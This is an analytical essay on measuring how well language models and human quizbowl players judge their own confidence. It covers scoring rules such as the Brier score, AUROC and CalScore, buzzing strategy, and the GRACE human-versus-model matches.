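AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, measures discrimination alone. Ties count as half. B's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2. That gives (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71. All of A's pairs are ties, so A scores 0.5.

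AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so B would still score 0.71 if it reported 99% and 98%, or 2% and 1%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for a deployed system. They are right when a person reads the scores, but the order can matter more for a machine playing a quiz, because its designers can adjust how confident it must be before it buzzes.

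Suppose a right answer wins one point and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a confidence threshold of 50%, both systems answer all ten questions and score two points each. If B's designers learn that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are usually wrong, they can raise its threshold to 80%. B then answers five questions, gets four right and scores three points. Changing the threshold can't improve A's score in this way, because A will answer either all ten questions or none.

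### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence tends to grow as questions get harder and to turn into underconfidence when they are easy, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. In classic experiments, people chose between two answers to general knowledge questions. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that they were typically overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more right.

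Language models show the same pattern. LifeEval tests for it by keeping the question the same and changing only the permitted error. When a guess had to be within one year, models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. With 20 years allowed, they reported 80.5% and their true chance was 92.0%, which made them underconfident by 11.5 points.

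Noise alone can make a player with no tendency to overestimate look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that people or models lose sight of their limits when questions get hard. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) helped make this argument prominent. For example, a player might sense its chances perfectly but report them 20 points too high or too low, equally often. On easy questions, where its true chance is 90%, it reports either 70% or 100%, since the scale doesn't go up to 110%. The average report is 85%, which looks like underconfidence. On hard questions, where its true chance is 10%, it reports either 30% or 0%, and the average of 15% looks like overconfidence.

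Luck in the number of right answers has a similar effect. Juslin and colleagues imagine several tests on which a player's confidence and true accuracy are both 75%. If luck raises the score on one test to 80%, the player appears 5 points underconfident. Tests on which bad luck lowers the score to 70% look "hard", and the player appears 5 points overconfident on them.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, puts this in general terms. Let *d* be the share of right answers on a test and *f* the average confidence, so that overconfidence is *f* − *d*. The hard-easy effect means that *d* and *f* − *d* move in opposite directions from test to test, or in other words that their covariance is negative:

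cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

This is negative whenever average confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. If a player's confidence is unrelated to the questions, cov(*d*, *f*) is zero and the effect always appears. It also appears for a player who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck changes *d* but not *f*. Merkle concludes that you can't tell how good a judge is from whether the effect appears.

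That conclusion seems right for ordinary tests, but LifeEval provides stronger evidence. It calculates accuracy from life tables, so luck in the marking cannot explain the result. Noise at the ends of the scale may still contribute, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. For Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose almost one point for every point of added difficulty (a slope of 0.996), so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the slope was only 0.053. This difference is meaningful despite Merkle's argument, because only DeepSeek-R1 was substantially adjusting its confidence to difficulty.

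### Comparing unequal players and unequal questions

Any noisy player may look overconfident on the hard opening clues of a tossup and underconfident on the easy last ones. Two players tested on different questions, or stopped at different points in the same question, can therefore show different gaps between confidence and accuracy even if they judge their own knowledge equally well. *GRACE*'s CalScore partly addresses this by giving most weight to clues where few people have answered correctly.

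Measured overconfidence depends on how researchers choose the questions as well as how hard the questions are. Juslin and colleagues pooled 95 results from sets of questions that researchers had selected and 35 from sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries. People were 73% confident on both, but they were right 64% of the time on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. This is probably because question writers favour surprising facts, for which normally reliable knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Difficulty explained only part of this gap. Among sets with about 65% right answers, overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 on random ones. Harvey (1997) had already noted that some overconfidence remained even after researchers corrected how they chose questions, so selection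 probably exaggerates human overconfidence but doesn't account for all of it.

The *GRACE* questions are an extreme case of selection. Sung and colleagues had writers watch GPT-3.5's guesses and revise the clues until it answered incorrectly, while keeping the questions fair to people. Such questions are good for finding weaknesses, but models are likely to be more overconfident on them than on ordinary trivia. They also put the model at a disadvantage in comparisons with people.

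Accuracy affects calibration scores even when the questions are identical. A system that is right 95% of the time can be at most 5 points overconfident, while one that is right 30% of the time can be 70 points overconfident. A stronger model may therefore have a smaller gap simply because its accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. The Brier score also favours accurate systems. A system that gets 90% right and reports 90% on everything scores 0.09, far better than the corrected B's 0.20, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

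Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two weather forecasters can meet this condition by predicting the same rain, but two quiz players usually cannot, even on the same question, because each is predicting whether its own answer is right. If one answers Van Gogh and the other answers Rodin, they are predicting different events with different chances.

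A common adjustment is to compare each player's Brier score with its own uncertainty term:

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty)

A and the 90% system then both score 0, which is appropriate because neither's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. B scores −0.04 before correction and 0.17 after. However, Gneiting and Raftery point out that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts. Researchers could instead match the players on accuracy by giving the stronger one harder questions, but then the two would be answering different questions, and the choice of questions could itself create a gap.

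## How do quiz competitions score the decision to answer?

Quizbowl gives points for answers, not for stated confidence. A player's score partly reflects calibration, but it also depends on the opponents, the value of the bonus and how many chances the player gets to buzz.

### The break-even point

Suppose a player's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, and the player must buzz now or not at all. A right answer wins 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so the average gain from buzzing is

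10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

This is above zero when *p* is above one-third. Buzzing gains 2.5 points on average at 50% and loses half a point at 30%.

Under QANTA's 2026 rules, a team can't lose points on a question once its opponents have answered it wrongly, so it should hear the whole question and then give its best guess, even if it is unsure.

The bonus makes guessing more attractive. A team that averages 15 of the 30 bonus points gets 25 points on average from winning a tossup, which lowers the break-even probability of being correct to one-sixth.

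An opponent who is likely to know the answer lowers it further. This may seem backwards, because a wrong buzz leaves the question to the opponent, but so does permanent silence. Let *V* be the value of winning the tossup, including the bonus, and let *q* be the chance that the opponents answer correctly if they have the question to themselves. The average change in the team's lead is then

- *pV* − (1 − *p*)(5 + *qV*) if it buzzes
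- −*qV* if it never buzzes

Buzzing is better when *p* is above 5 ÷ (5 + *V*(1 + *q*)):

| Value of winning the tossup | Opponents never know the answer | Opponents always know it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (no bonus) | 33% | 20% |
| 25 points (average bonus of 15) | 17% | 9% |

Tesauro and colleagues found the same effect in *Jeopardy!*, where the equal reward and penalty would otherwise put the break-even point at 50%. In their simulations of early play, answering a $1,000 clue correctly raised a player's chance of winning by about 3.25 percentage points, and leaving the clue to the opponents lowered it by 0.96. That puts the break-even point at 3.25 ÷ (2 × 3.25 + 0.96), or 44%. Human contestants in Watson's practice games were surprised that it would buzz with only 50% confidence, and some objected loudly.

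The threshold rises sharply after someone else has answered wrongly. In simulations where contestants tended to miss the same clues, it was about 67% after one wrong answer and 78% after two, because a clue that others have missed is probably hard. Quizbowl players should also become less sure of their guess after an opponent's wrong answer, but they should still answer because they no longer risk a penalty.

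### Buzz now or wait?

Even when guessing now is better than never answering, waiting may be better still. Suppose a player is 50% sure now and will be 90% sure after the next clue. Buzzing now earns an average of 2.5 points, and buzzing after the clue earns an average of 8.5 if the question is still available. Counting only the player's own points on the tossup, waiting is better unless the opponent has at least a 71% chance of answering correctly first.

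This helps explain why Das and Provath wrote the one-third rule into the design of their winning entry but set it to buzz only at 90% confidence. On a small set of practice questions, raising the threshold from 75% to 90% increased the average score from −0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 point. A high threshold can also compensate for overconfidence, so the threshold alone doesn't show whether the designers wanted more clues or distrusted the model's confidence.

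Rodriguez and colleagues used records of people playing quizbowl online to measure a system's timing without staging a match for every question. They let *t* be the fraction of the question revealed so far, and π(*t*) the share of records in which the player had not yet answered correctly. A system that answers correctly at *t* should beat a typical player with probability π(*t*). *Expected wins* is the average of these probabilities over all questions, counting zero when the system answers wrongly or never answers.

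They fitted a curve to the records, which they print as π(*t*) = 0.0775*t* − 1.278*t*² + 0.588*t*³. This gives 0 at the start of the question, when nobody has answered and the value should be 1, so the formula seems to have lost a constant of 1. (*GRACE* reprints it with the same omission.) With the constant restored, the curve looks sensible:

| Question revealed | Chance of beating a typical player with a right answer |
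|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.39 |

Halfway through a question, a guess with a 50% chance of being right is worth 0.40 expected wins, slightly more than a certain answer at the end. Waiting for certainty is therefore a poor strategy against this typical player. However, expected wins scores a wrong buzz as zero, the same as silence, so it leaves out the 5-point penalty. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the metric rewards early buzzes too much on the most heavily played questions.

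They used expected wins to compare ways of deciding when to buzz, with the same system supplying the guesses each time. A simple confidence threshold scored 0.013 expected wins. A neural network that tracked how the guesses changed over time scored 0.302, and an ideal buzzer that answered as soon as the guesser settled on the right answer would have scored 0.502. Sung and colleagues later chose the buzz thresholds for their human–model matches by maximising expected wins, so their models were tuned to beat an average player rather than to buzz at the break-even point.

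A typical player is a crude stand-in for a particular opponent. With perfect knowledge of the opponent, a system would sometimes hold back even when it had the right answer, let the opponent blunder, and then answer without competition. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained systems to learn some of this from the records of 3,610 online players. The systems received an opponent's average buzzing position, error rate and number of questions answered. Here is how the best of them compared with one that ignored its opponents:

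| When the opponent usually buzzes | Average points, ignoring opponents | Average points, modelling opponents | Wrong early buzzes, ignoring / modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the question | −0.46 | −0.46 | 9% / 6% |
| Second quarter | 1.48 | 1.92 | 14% / 10% |
| Third quarter | −2.76 | −1.44 | 30% / 18% |
| Last quarter | −1.97 | 0.56 | 38% / 22% |

Knowing the opponent did not help the system score more points against fast players, who leave little time to wait, but it cut wrong buzzes by about 40% against slow ones. On a question about ribosomes, the system usually buzzed just before its opponent would have, and it waited longer if the opponent had already answered wrongly.

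Some of the gain may come from training. The system that ignored opponents learned from a separate set of rewards, while the other learned from points in the game. A third system also learned from game points but had no separate component for opponents. It averaged 0.95 points over all questions, compared with 1.29 for the best system and 0.80 for the one that ignored opponents.

All three systems took their guesses and confidence from the same model. Against one group of opponents, however, 30% of one system's buzzes were wrong, compared with 18% of another's, so a high rate of wrong buzzes may reflect buzzing too early rather than overconfidence.

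### Calibrated at every clue, overconfident at the buzz

Even when the opponent doesn't affect the result, a system can be perfectly calibrated at every clue and badly overconfident when it buzzes. For example, suppose a system makes one guess on each of 1,000 tossups and never changes it, and half the guesses are right. At each clue, it reports 90% confidence in nine in ten of the right guesses and one in ten of the wrong ones, selected at random and independently of earlier clues. It reports 10% confidence in the rest.

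At each clue, the model gives 90% confidence to 500 guesses, of which 450 are right, and 10% confidence to another 500, of which 50 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

Now suppose it buzzes the first time it reports 90%. On average, this happens:

| Clue | New right buzzes | New wrong buzzes | Accuracy of new buzzes | Accuracy of all buzzes so far |
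|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 10% | 79% |

Nearly all the right guesses lead to a buzz at once. Most of the wrong ones don't, but each has another one-in-ten chance of being reported with high confidence at every later clue. After 20 clues, the system has buzzed correctly 500 times and wrongly about 439 times. It reported 90% confidence every time it buzzed, but it was right only 53% of the time.

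In general, accuracy after *n* clues is

(1 − 0.1ⁿ) ÷ [(1 − 0.1ⁿ) + (1 − 0.9ⁿ)]

The system mistakenly ignores its earlier low confidence reports. A report of 90% is nine times as likely for a right guess as for a wrong one, so it should multiply the odds of being right by nine, and a report of 10% should divide them by nine. The odds start at 1 to 1. After a low report and then a high one, they return to 1 to 1, or 50%, which matches the accuracy of new buzzes at the second clue. After two low reports and a high one, they are 1 to 9, or 10%, which matches the accuracy of new buzzes at the third clue.

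If the system combined its reports in this way and buzzed when the odds reached 9 to 1, it would eventually buzz on all 500 right guesses and only about 56 of the wrong ones, so 90% of its buzzes would be right. More generally, waiting for a high value can't produce overconfidence if a system's confidence always equals the chance that its current guess is right given everything it has seen, including its own earlier reports of low confidence. That confidence already takes account of everything that led to the buzz.

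The example exaggerates the problem for language models. The imaginary system's reported confidences vary independently, but a language model receives the whole question so far at each clue, so its successive confidences should be closely related. Some of the variation is probably still noise, and the *GRACE* prompt asks for a new answer at each clue without showing the model its earlier confidence. QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* mentions up to about 20 stopping points per tossup. With that many, noise is more likely to trigger a buzz at one of them, as it may have done for Das and Provath's system.

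The learned buzzer that Rodriguez and colleagues describe partly avoids the problem because its inputs include how much the top guess's score has changed and whether the top guess itself has just changed. They give the example of a system that switches from the Hope Diamond to *Parasaurolophus*, a dinosaur, and then to the Tennis Court Oath. Such a system probably doesn't know the answer, however high its latest score.

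### How CalScore works

Sung and colleagues wanted a measure that would use a model's confidence at every clue and also take account of what people knew at that point. *CalScore* is an error, so lower is better. It uses three numbers for each clue *t*:

- *c*ₜ is the model's confidence in its guess, from 0 to 1.
- *g*ₜ is 1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- *h*ₜ measures how well human teams have done by that clue, from 0 to 1.

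Each clue contributes (1 − *h*ₜ) × *g*ₜ × *c*ₜ. A right guess counts for the model and a wrong one against it, in proportion to the model's confidence. Both count for less as more people get the answer. The average over the clues, *x*, lies between −1 and 1.

A function *r* then converts *x* to a scale from 0 to 1. It starts from the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from about 0.269 when *x* is −1 to about 0.731 when *x* is 1, and stretches that range to fill the whole scale:

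*r*(*x*) ≈ (σ(*x*) − 0.269) ÷ 0.462

The function *r* turns −1 into 0, 0 into 0.5, and 1 into 1. A question's CalScore is 1 − *r*(*x*), and a model's overall CalScore is the average over all questions. Sung and colleagues also report a version without the human weights, which they call model calibration error.

Take a question with three clues, on which a model is wrong twice and then right:

| Clue | Confidence | Guess | *h* | Without human weights | With human weights |
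|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | wrong | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.2 | −0.70 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.6 | +0.90 | +0.36 |
| Average | | | | −0.133 | −0.267 |
| Error | | | | **0.572** | **0.643** |

The function *r* makes little difference here. A straight line between the same endpoints would have given errors of 0.567 and 0.633.

ECE treats a wrong answer given with 90% confidence the same at the first clue as at the last, although people are much less likely to catch the mistake at the first. CalScore is meant to account for this difference. ECE also needs many answers to measure accuracy reliably at each confidence level, while CalScore gives a result for every question. Sung and colleagues used these results to find questions on which models did very badly, such as one on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

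### Does CalScore measure calibration?

CalScore is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can score higher by misreporting its confidence. If a guess has a true chance *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *c*, the clue contributes an average of *c*(2*p* − 1) before the human weighting. When the true chance is 60%, reporting 60% contributes 0.12 and reporting 100% contributes 0.20. As with absolute error, the best report jumps from 0% to 100% when the true chance passes one-half. That threshold also doesn't match the game, where answering breaks even at a chance of one-third or lower.

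It also mixes calibration with accuracy. Without the human weights, *x* equals accuracy minus average absolute error. In the example, accuracy is 0.333 and the average absolute error is 0.467, so *x* is −0.133. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a high error just because its accuracy is low. Without the human weights, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has an error of about 0.13, while one that is right 10% of the time and always reports 10% has an error of about 0.54.

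A model that reports zero confidence in every answer gets a CalScore of exactly 0.5, where lower is better. All six models that Sung and colleagues tested did worse, with 0.588 for the best of them, so each could have improved its score by always reporting zero. Comparing CalScore with ECE and the Brier score is misleading because CalScore starts from a different baseline and includes a penalty for ignorance. Sung and colleagues make this comparison when they conclude, from CalScore's usually higher errors, that the other two measures underestimate calibration problems.

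Another difficulty is that the human weighting discounts late clues, where models do best, because people answer more questions correctly as the clues get easier. GPT-4's accuracy on the *GRACE* questions was 7% after a fifth of the clues and 52% at the end. In the three-clue example, the weights removed 0.54 from the credit for the right answer but only 0.14 from the penalty for the wrong ones. Every model's error rose when Sung and colleagues added the weights, and they take this as evidence that models are especially badly calibrated compared with people. But the error would also rise for a perfectly calibrated player whose right answers came mostly late.

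The meaning of *h* is also unclear. Sung and colleagues describe 1 − *h* as the proportion of people who have not yet answered correctly, but their formula for *h* divides the correct human buzzes so far by all human buzzes so far, which measures how accurate the buzzes have been. If only one team in ten has buzzed, and it answered correctly, the description makes *h* 0.1 and the clue keeps 90% of its weight, while the formula makes *h* 1 and leaves the clue with no weight. The formula is also undefined before anyone has buzzed, because it divides zero by zero.

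A Brier score weighted by 1 − *h*, with *h* defined as in the description, would keep the emphasis on clues that people find hard and give a result for each question. It would still reward honest confidence, because the weights don't depend on the model's output. It would not separate calibration from accuracy, but no single score in common use both does that and rewards honest confidence.

CalScore also counts clues that come after the model would have buzzed. To avoid this, Sung and colleagues sketch an alternative that treats confidence as the probability of buzzing. In the three-clue example, the model would buzz at the first clue with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. That leaves a probability of 0.12 for the third clue, where the model first has the right answer, so its score before any comparison with people is 0.12 out of 1. The alternative penalizes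 a model for being confident too early, but a real system with a 90% threshold would have waited for the third clue and answered correctly.

### How QANTA scores its competitors

QANTA credits CalScore with inspiring its 2025 tossup score, but its own score uses only the decision to buzz. A system earned 1 point for buzzing correctly before a human did, lost half a point for a wrong early buzz and got nothing for a missed chance. The organisers calculated the score by comparing each system's buzzes with recorded human buzzes. They used the results to choose finalists, and live matches decided the final ranking.

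These points have the same one-third break-even as the game, and a system can miss out on many of them by answering slowly. The 2026 leaderboard kept the scheme. Das and Provath's system buzzed on 94.2% of the questions with 72.5% accuracy, which would have earned it about 0.55 points per question if speed hadn't mattered. It scored 0.238, presumably because many of its right answers came after a person had already given one.

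The leaderboard has a "calibration" column for bonus questions, where systems report a confidence between 0 and 1. QANTA defines calibration through the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness. The published values make sense only if the organisers subtract this average from 100%, so that higher is better. One system scored 100% on calibration without getting any answers right. It could do this by reporting zero confidence every time, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a teammate.

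The measure does more harm at high confidence levels. A system that always reports 100% confidence has an absolute error of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its "calibration" equals its accuracy. Das and Provath's system answered 89.1% of bonus parts correctly. A system with that accuracy would score 80.6% if it reported 89.1% confidence every time, which would be perfectly calibrated, but 89.1% if it always reported 100%. Their entry scored 88.2%, which doesn't show whether its confidence was well calibrated.

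Under QANTA's *Computer Rules* for 2026, a system must submit an answer at each decision point and choose whether to commit to it. It may also report a confidence, which the organisers use only for analysis, not for scoring. The rules call tossups "calibrated" questions, meaning that timing counts.

Under the 2026 rules, a correct commitment earns 10 points, plus 3, 2 or 1 if it comes in the first, second or third quarter of the question. Committing correctly at the first opportunity earns another 2. The rules list no deduction for a wrong commitment, so by the end of a question any guess is better than none. If a commitment is final and a system is sure to know the answer by the last quarter, it should commit in the first quarter only when its confidence is above 10/13, or 77%. Under expected wins, the same system should answer a quarter of the way through at 41% confidence, so the 2026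 rules reward speed much less. They also reduce a system's points in proportion to its size. A 250-megabyte system in the 500-megabyte class keeps only half its points, so the final totals don't measure judgement alone.

Scoring commitments seems better than the leaderboard's calibration column, because a system can't gain by inflating its confidence unless that improves its decisions. But a commitment, like a buzz, reveals little about how confident the system was, so anyone who relies on the reported confidence could still be badly misled.

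Under QANTA's 2026 rules for human teams, a correct answer to one part of a bonus earns 10 points if the team doesn't look at the AI answers and 5 if it does. If we ignore the small reward for abstaining, looking is worthwhile only when it more than doubles the team's chance of being right. A team that is 40% sure of its own answer would need to expect more than 80% accuracy with help.

After looking, the team can also abstain and earn 1 point if nobody had the right answer. If everyone has proposed the same answer and it has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of 5*p* points and abstaining earns 1 − *p*, so the team should answer whenever *p* is above one-sixth.

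## When people played against models, who judged their own answers better?

The most detailed evidence comes from the *GRACE* matches, in which human teams played GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. People were generally better at knowing when to answer. Their advantage was much clearer against GPT-4 and Mistral than against GPT-4o, which won most of its games. All three models were released in 2023 or 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

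### How experts wrote the questions

Sung and colleagues recruited six writers and ten editors through a public quizbowl forum. As a writer worked, an interface showed GPT-3.5's guess after every sentence, its confidence, and where it would buzz. The writers had to produce questions that the model would get wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, but that most people could answer by the end.

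The answer to one question is "three". An early draft mentioned that this number of characters appears in the name of a Chinese classic, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The final version describes a work that opens with the statement that people are born good. The easy clue, the number of kingdoms in the title of a novel by Luo Guanzhong, comes only at the end.

The 243 finished questions were also hard for newer models. This is how often their best guess was right as the clues came out:

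| Share of clues revealed | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 9% |
| 40% | 24% | 23% |
| 60% | 31% | 32% |
| 80% | 40% | 43% |
| 100% | 52% | 54% |

Both models stayed below 50% until at least 90% of the clues had been revealed. On *TrickMe*, an older set that people had also written to fool computers, GPT-4 reached 80% after only 60% of the clues.

The researchers made the questions this hard because they considered public quizbowl questions too easy for modern models, and a model that is nearly always right has few chances to be confidently wrong. They also argue that users expect a machine's confidence to be at least as reliable as a person's, and are often unprepared when it isn't. They therefore wanted to find mistakes that models make and people avoid. Editors checked every question for ambiguity, so that a wrong answer would reflect a weakness in the model rather than the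 question.

### How the matches and the survey worked

The tournament took place at MIT, at Berkeley and online. Seventeen human teams played 93 matches, 55 against a model and 38 against each other. The players had an average of five and a half years of quizbowl experience, and the top three teams at each site were due to win cash prizes.

The models gave their guesses beforehand instead of listening to the moderator. The researchers split each question into short clues, averaging 13 words, and asked each model for its best guess after every clue. The prompt included similar questions from past quizzes, with their answers. When the moderator reached the point where a model was due to buzz, a buzzer sounded and someone announced the model's guess.

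Matches record a player's guess only when the player buzzes. If a person wrongly thinks "Rodin" after the first clue but has doubts and stays silent, the wrong guess is never recorded. In the separate survey, fifteen players each wrote down their guesses for 35 to 40 questions. With these guesses, one can measure how often people buzz when their guess is right and how often they buzz when it is wrong, as one can for the models.

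### Who won, and who buzzed well

QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* lists the results at each site. Added together, the models' records against human teams are:

| Model | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 3 |

These totals are approximate, since they add up to 56 games and the paper reports 55. They also combine human teams with very different results. Online, four of the eight teams each won three games against models, and one won none.

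A team that knows a great deal can have a strong record even if poor judgement leads it to make some rash buzzes, because a right answer wins twice as many points as a wrong one loses. Sung and colleagues therefore looked at the buzzes themselves. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made substantially more wrong buzzes per match than the human teams did. All the models, GPT-4 most of all, were prone to buzzing wrongly early in a question, when few clues had been given. Mistral made far fewer correct buzzes than any other model or human team.

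The researchers also sorted the human teams into four groups by their number of correct buzzes. The top group's rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice the best model's. GPT-4's rate was briefly higher than the top group's, but for most of the question it was lower than that of half the human teams.

The top group leads partly because the researchers selected its teams for having many correct buzzes. The group is also small, since it can include only four or five of the seventeen teams. In addition, people and models faced different opponents. People's totals include games against Mistral, which often buzzed late and so left them plenty of time to answer, while no model played against Mistral.

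GPT-4o doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that models buzzed wrongly more often than people and correctly less often. That would make its ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes worse than people's, but they report that it was slightly better in every subject, while GPT-4's was worse in every subject. Most likely, GPT-4o buzzed more than the average human team, both correctly and incorrectly, and only the best teams outclassed it. This would also fit its 14 wins.

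### Less accurate but better calibrated

In their paper's abstract, published in July 2025, Sung and colleagues describe people as less accurate than models but generally better calibrated. This is compatible with the finding that the top human teams were more accurate than any model, because the two statements concern different groups of people.

The first statement relies mainly on the survey, which measured how often an individual's guess was right after a given number of clues, whether or not the person would have buzzed. For most of a question, the lower three-quarters of the players were less accurate than the best models, but the top quarter, about four people, did better. The second statement is about the strongest teams in the tournament, where teammates could pool their knowledge and any of them could buzz. More precisely, then, most individual players knew less than GPT-4 and GPT-4o,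 while the best players and teams knew more.

The lower three groups of human teams knew less, but Sung and colleagues point out that they still typically had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes than the models. If the models' guesses were right more often but their buzzes were not, ignorance can't explain the difference, and the models must have been choosing the wrong moments to answer.

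The survey allows a more direct test. At most points in a question, people were more than 50% likely to buzz if their guess was right, while every model was below 45%. When their guess was wrong, people were usually less likely to buzz than the models, and GPT-4 was the most likely of all. (At one point the paper describes the models' figure as the chance of being right given a buzz, which is a different quantity, but the chart's caption compares the same thing on both sides.)

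This is the study's best evidence that people judged their own answers better than the models did, because no single change to the threshold could have closed both gaps.

However, the evidence comes from only fifteen people, one of whom had a sharp rise in wrong buzzes near the end of questions. The survey's own scoring also gave people good reason to buzz freely. A wrong buzz lost 5 points, and a correct one earned up to 20, falling steadily to zero as the clues ran out. Halfway through a question, buzzing gained points on average whenever the guess had more than a one-third chance of being right. This makes people's restraint on wrong guesses more impressive, but their readiness to buzz on right ones less so.

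### How far off was the models' confidence?

Only the models have numerical confidences to score. The researchers tested the three models from the matches and three versions of Meta's Llama. The six models' ECE values, given earlier, ranged from 0.22 to 0.83. The table below shows their other scores. In each cell, the first figure is for stated confidence and the second is for token probabilities. Lower is better for every score.

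| Model | Brier score | CalScore without human weights | CalScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.274 / 0.380 | 0.584 / 0.672 | 0.588 / 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 / 0.341 | 0.601 / 0.654 | 0.604 / 0.661 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.373 / 0.323 | 0.685 / 0.651 | 0.719 / 0.679 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.490 / 0.774 | 0.739 / 0.825 | 0.803 / 0.921 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.623 / 0.302 | 0.774 / 0.675 | 0.843 / 0.718 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.716 / 0.553 | 0.790 / 0.766 | 0.881 / 0.846 |

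Even the best Brier scores are poor. Averaged over a whole question, GPT-4o's guesses were right roughly 30% of the time. Reporting 30% confidence after every clue would have given it a score of about 0.21, which is better than the 0.266 it got with its stated confidence. Its miscalibration therefore outweighed any benefit from distinguishing good guesses from bad ones.

Unlike the Brier score and ECE, CalScore without the human weights can show whether confidence was too high or too low. It adds a model's confidence when a guess is right and subtracts it when the guess is wrong. A guess with confidence *c* that is right with probability *c* therefore contributes *c*(2*c* − 1) on average, which has a minimum of −0.125 at 25% confidence. If the true chance is higher than *c*, the contribution is higher too. A model that was calibrated or underconfident at every level would therefore have an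 error of at most about 0.58, after allowing for the curve that converts the average to the final scale.

All twelve errors in that column are above 0.58, so every model was overconfident on these questions over at least part of the scale, however the researchers obtained its confidence. The result is clear for most of the models but marginal for GPT-4's stated confidence, whose error of 0.584 is so close to the limit that chance could explain the difference.

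### What misled the models

The models did best when a clue contained a name closely tied to the answer, however obscure. They did well on a question about Brooklyn that mentioned the neighbourhood of Midwood, and on one that named the protein TRF2 and asked about telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. They did badly when a question described something without naming it, such as a piece by Ravel or a Jewish birth ceremony. They also struggled with questions that had several plausible answers, such as one about fish as a Buddhist symbol, because other animals have symbolic meanings in Buddhism.

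Literature was people's best subject, but it was the worst or second worst for every model. All the models did relatively well in science.

Players noticed much of this during the games. Several found GPT-4 "too aggressive". Another thought the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it. One question about Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, a local author. GPT-4 answered Hurston, the most famous name connected with the town, instead of the writer who made the trip. The human players correctly answered Walker.

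Hurston is an understandable mistake, but on a question about *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein's treatise, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". No human player gave an answer so far from the right one. Models also invented schools of philosophy, buzzed before any real clue had appeared, and gave a song title when the answer should have been a surname.

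Some of these oddities may come from the prompt, which asked for the title of the Wikipedia page that best answered the last part of the question. Songs are more likely than surnames to have Wikipedia pages, so the prompt may have encouraged that last mistake. The prompt doesn't explain why a model would be confident that a work of philosophy was a children's book.

### How much of the gap did the design create?

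The instructions to the writers are a serious problem for the study's main conclusion. According to a footnote, the researchers asked writers to keep GPT-3.5's confidence in correct answers low until the last two sentences, and encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. The study then found that models were overconfident when wrong and underconfident when right, which is the pattern the writers had been asked to produce.

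This effect could be large. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 draft clues and gets 90 right. The writers then rewrite 60 of the clues it got right and keep all ten that it got wrong. The model is right on 30 of the 40 original clues that remain, or 75%, so it now looks 15 points overconfident even though its answers and confidence on those clues haven't changed.

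The writers saw only GPT-3.5's guesses, so the result isn't circular for the models in the matches. How much the writers' choice of clues disadvantaged those models depends on how many of GPT-3.5's mistakes they share. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same developer, and the accuracy figures suggest considerable overlap, though the *GRACE* questions may just be harder. People weren't disadvantaged in the same way, because the writers had no tool to find clues that made quizbowl players confidently wrong, and the editors removed anything that seemed unfair to players.

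The buzz threshold creates a separate difficulty. A model produces a continuous score, but a match needs a decision, so the researchers had to choose a threshold. Sung (2025) explains in *Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* that, to compare models fairly with people, they set it using questions from a 2023 exhibition in which expert players faced ChatGPT. Using ordinary questions also kept them from tailoring the threshold to the test.

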